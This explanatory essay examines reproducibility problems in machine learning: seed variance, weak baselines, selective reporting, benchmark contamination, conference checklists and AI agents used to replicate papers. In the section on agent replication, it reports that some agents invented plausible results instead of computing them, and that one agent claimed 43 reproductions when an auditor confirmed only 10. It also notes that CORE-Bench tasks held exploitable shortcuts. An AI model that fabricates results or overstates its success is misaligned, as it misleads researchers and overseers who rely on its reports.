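In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues drew attention to how codebases and random seeds affect results. They trained simulated robots with several well-known algorithms, usually five times per setting. They also compared different codebases for the same algorithm, keeping most other factors constant. According to *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they found that differences in implementation could change performance drastically.

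In their best-known experiment, they ran a single algorithm with ten seeds and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep reinforcement learning paper they reviewed had used five seeds or fewer. The experiment shows that results from five seeds can mislead, but not how often. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and about six of those splits would show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance alone.

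In follow-up work, *How Many Random Seeds?* calculated how many runs a comparison needs, and *Deterministic Implementations* tested sources of randomness one at a time. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) examined the undocumented techniques that each codebase used, because Henderson and colleagues had not traced the gaps between codebases to particular lines of code. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) now tells readers that "a single lucky seed is not evidence" and advises them to save enough information to rerun each seed.

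The advice is harder to follow when one run takes 41 hours on eight GPUs, and Tang and colleagues still trained only once per cell.

### Weak baselines, selective reporting and contamination

A published gain can be false even if every run behind it reproduces exactly, for example because the baseline is weak. A gain is the difference between the new method's score and the baseline's, so a low baseline score inflates it. Researchers will look for a bug when their own method scores poorly, but they have less reason to check a poor baseline score because it makes their method look better.

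Gundersen and colleagues cite examples from several fields. In language modelling, LSTMs, an older type of neural network, beat more recent designs once researchers regularized the LSTMs properly. A study of image generators found no evidence that the newer algorithms it tested consistently beat the original algorithm from 2014.

The same dispute arose in reinforcement learning for language models in 2025. OpenRS had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but these mostly disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues scored the starting model and the trained models in the same way. A year later, Limozin and colleagues corrected results in the mixed-policy papers and showed that bugs in training could also weaken a baseline.

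Selective reporting can produce an apparent gain even if the baseline is sound. Suppose a team tries ten prompts for writing synthetic data, trains once on each dataset and publishes the best result. If all ten datasets are equally good and runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score will be about 1.5 points above the average by luck. In Hua and colleagues' BERT runs on RTE, the best of 25 seeds beat the average by 2.4 points. This can happen without anyone deliberately hiding results, because the team may regard the other nine prompts as early drafts.

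Contamination means that the answers are available to the system under test. A language model's pretraining text may include the test questions, or an agent may find the answers in the files it receives. The latter happened in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can rerun the code of published studies. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined the benchmark's 45 hardest tasks and found 20 with shortcuts, such as a file that already contained the result. It also found errors in 15 tasks. The shortcuts had been hard to notice because earlier agents rarely got far enough to exploit them.

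Contamination doesn't always change the conclusion. After Nadgir and colleagues repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, the best agents still scored between 97% and 100%.

Training in a second codebase can expose a weak baseline, and rerunning the winning method with new seeds removes most of the effect of luck in selecting it. Neither helps much against contamination, because a model trained on the test answers will score too high in both codebases.

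### Do the remedies work?

Conferences responded to these concerns with reproducibility checklists, on which authors state whether they have reported details such as data splits and hardware. NeurIPS introduced one in 2019, AAAI and IJCAI in 2021, and ICML in 2023. ICLR has invited an optional reproducibility statement since 2022.

Coakley and colleagues tested whether documentation improved faster after the checklist. They tracked seven items at five conferences, and only 15 of the 35 trends were steeper afterwards, fewer than the 17 or 18 expected by chance. Hardware was the main exception. At NeurIPS, the share of papers describing their hardware rose by 0.8 percentage points per year before the checklist and by 11.7 per year after it.

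This is weaker evidence against checklists than it seems. The share for open datasets has already reached 91%, so it cannot keep rising at its old rate, and the ICML data cover only two years after its checklist. Still, the large rise in code sharing began before any of the checklists, so the checklists can't have started it.

Checklists also depend on honest and careful answers, which reviewers rarely verify. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri et al.) used an AI agent to compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. Code had been released for 87 of the papers, but the agent found code for every traced result in only eight. It reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code and code that didn't match the paper's description. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% of them incorrect.

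Released code is more useful for explaining a result than for confirming it, because complete code can still contain bugs. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* points out that such bugs may even improve the published result, in which case rerunning the code will confirm it. Similarly, rerunning LUFFY's published baseline command with the original library versions would give the same weakened baseline. But Limozin and colleagues were able to find out why the baseline was weak because the command had been published.

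Reproducibility challenges give researchers a reason to reproduce published studies. The ML Reproducibility Challenge (2026) grew out of a 2018 event at ICLR and became an official track of NeurIPS in 2026. It accepted 16 papers, including two pairs that each examine the same study. The five conferences in Coakley and colleagues' survey published 12,026 papers in 2024, so a challenge of this size can check only a tiny share of them.

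Checking papers before publication may do more good, because the authors can still correct them. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes agents that checked 74 figures and 59 tables for a conference. The organizers then raised unresolved problems with the authors. Running all the code took 6.34 hours, or about three minutes per figure or table. This kind of audit is practical for small experiments, but a single EntiGraph training run would take more than six times as long as the whole audit.

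The evidence for releasing logs and configurations comes mostly from individual cases, such as CroCo's audit for the two training bugs. Raff found that whether a paper could be reproduced was related to whether it specified its hyperparameters. But a released configuration can also contradict the paper. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found seven papers out of 100 whose model card or configuration file gave a different setting from the text.

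### Replication by AI agents

AI agents could make replication cheap enough to become routine. They can test whether a result depends on its implementation only if they write their own code instead of running the original. The table shows the best results on three recent benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | code and data | 100% of 39 tasks |
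| RECLAIM, first tier | code, data and trained weights | 41% of 34 papers |
| RECLAIM, second tier | code and data | 27% of 33 papers |
| RECLAIM, third tier | the paper and public data | 15% of 33 papers |
| PRBench | a physics paper | average score of 34%, no complete success |

CORE-Bench and the first tier of RECLAIM both supply working materials, but agents' scores on them differ widely. CORE-Bench takes its tasks from a website that packages research code with everything needed to run it, and includes only studies that its developers could reproduce. RECLAIM uses NeurIPS 2025 papers with whatever their authors released. The agent has to install the software, choose the right experiment and reproduce one published number within a set tolerance.

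RECLAIM's figures probably understate what the best agents can do. Salunkhe and colleagues tested three open-weight models and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, but left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. Models also get better at replication when developers train them for it. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained an agent with 27 billion weights that beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not been trained on.

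Writing the code from the paper is harder. PaperBench, the best-known test of this, withholds the authors' code for 20 ICML 2024 papers and grades each attempt with a detailed rubric that the authors helped write. *PRBench* (2026) found that agents often understood a physics paper's method but failed to turn it into correct code. Some invented plausible results instead of computing them.

Hans and Bilionis (2026) had much better results in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*. They gave agents a workflow that turns each claim into a target and requires recorded evidence for it. In 12 runs on four papers, the agents matched all 158 targets. However, the agents divided the papers into targets themselves, and did so differently from run to run. RECLAIM instead fixed one target per paper in advance and had another model audit the evidence. One of its agents claimed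 43 successful reproductions, but the auditor confirmed only 10.

The most common mistake in RECLAIM, seen in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method first checked the new component against a number in the paper, as in the parity checks described earlier. Failed runs used only 29% of their budget on average, so lack of computing time was rarely the obstacle.

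In another 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but its result fell outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the cause was the agent's error, the seed or the hardware, because they ran each agent once per paper and had no human reproduction for comparison. Using an agent instead of a human therefore doesn't solve the problem of explaining why two codebases give different results.

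An agent that reruns the authors' code will reproduce any bugs in it. An agent that writes its own training loop might avoid them, but its code may be less independent than it looks. The authors' code may have been in the model's training data, and coding agents can make the same mistakes as one another, as they did in the 69 agent-written versions of one program.

For now, agents may be most useful as assistants. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomized experiment in which people reproduced results from 20 machine learning and social science papers, with or without an agent. The agent cut the time by more than half. The true saving is probably larger, because a fifth of the people working alone reached the three-hour limit before finishing.

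### Is "crisis" the right word?

The available counts don't show that reproducibility has become worse, though the word "crisis" suggests it has. Raff found no relation between a paper's year of publication and the chance of reproducing it. Raff notes that this could mean there is no crisis or that one has lasted for decades. Code and data sharing has clearly improved since 2014.

Other sciences have reproducibility problems too. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) covers 64 recent articles from a leading psychology journal. Independent teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, and 28.4% when they started from the raw data. Standards in psychology and machine learning differ too much for a direct comparison, but in both fields success depends heavily on how much of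 the work the original authors have already done for the reproducer.

Sceptics can also argue that unreliable papers do little harm because repeated use shows which methods work. Thousands of people have trained models with Adam and LoRA, and would have abandoned them if they did not work. Large companies can also test ideas themselves. 机器之心 quotes an OpenAI researcher who complains of exaggeration and fakery in conference papers, and reports that people at the leading labs hardly read these papers any more.

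Reuse tests large effects well but small ones poorly. Suppose one in five new datasets is 1 point better than the old one and the rest are only as good as the old one. Each team trains once on its new dataset and once on the old one, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, and publishes if the new dataset scores at least 1 point higher. Out of 100 teams, 20 have a better dataset, and about 10 of them will publish. About 19 of the other 80 will publish by luck, so only about a third of the published gains are real. If the better datasets were 10 points better and teams published only leads of at least 5 points, almost none of the published gains would be due to luck.

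Later users are unlikely to correct these errors. Training on either SPA's or EntiGraph's data gives a model that answers more questions than before, so someone who uses only one can't tell which is better. Few users will train on both, and fewer still will run the 16 repetitions per dataset needed to detect a 1-point difference reliably. The ranking can therefore stay wrong for years while both datasets remain in use.

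Faults in software can persist through reuse for the same reason. Models still learned with both BERTAdam and the mean of means, so most users had no reason to look for a fault.

A difference too small for users to notice may not matter in a single choice between two datasets, but a training recipe combines many such choices. If ten of them each lower accuracy by a point, the final model could be several points worse. Errors in comparisons can also misdirect research. Several teams developed mixed-policy methods partly because a faulty baseline made the standard pipeline look weak, and ordinary use of those methods would not have revealed the mistake.
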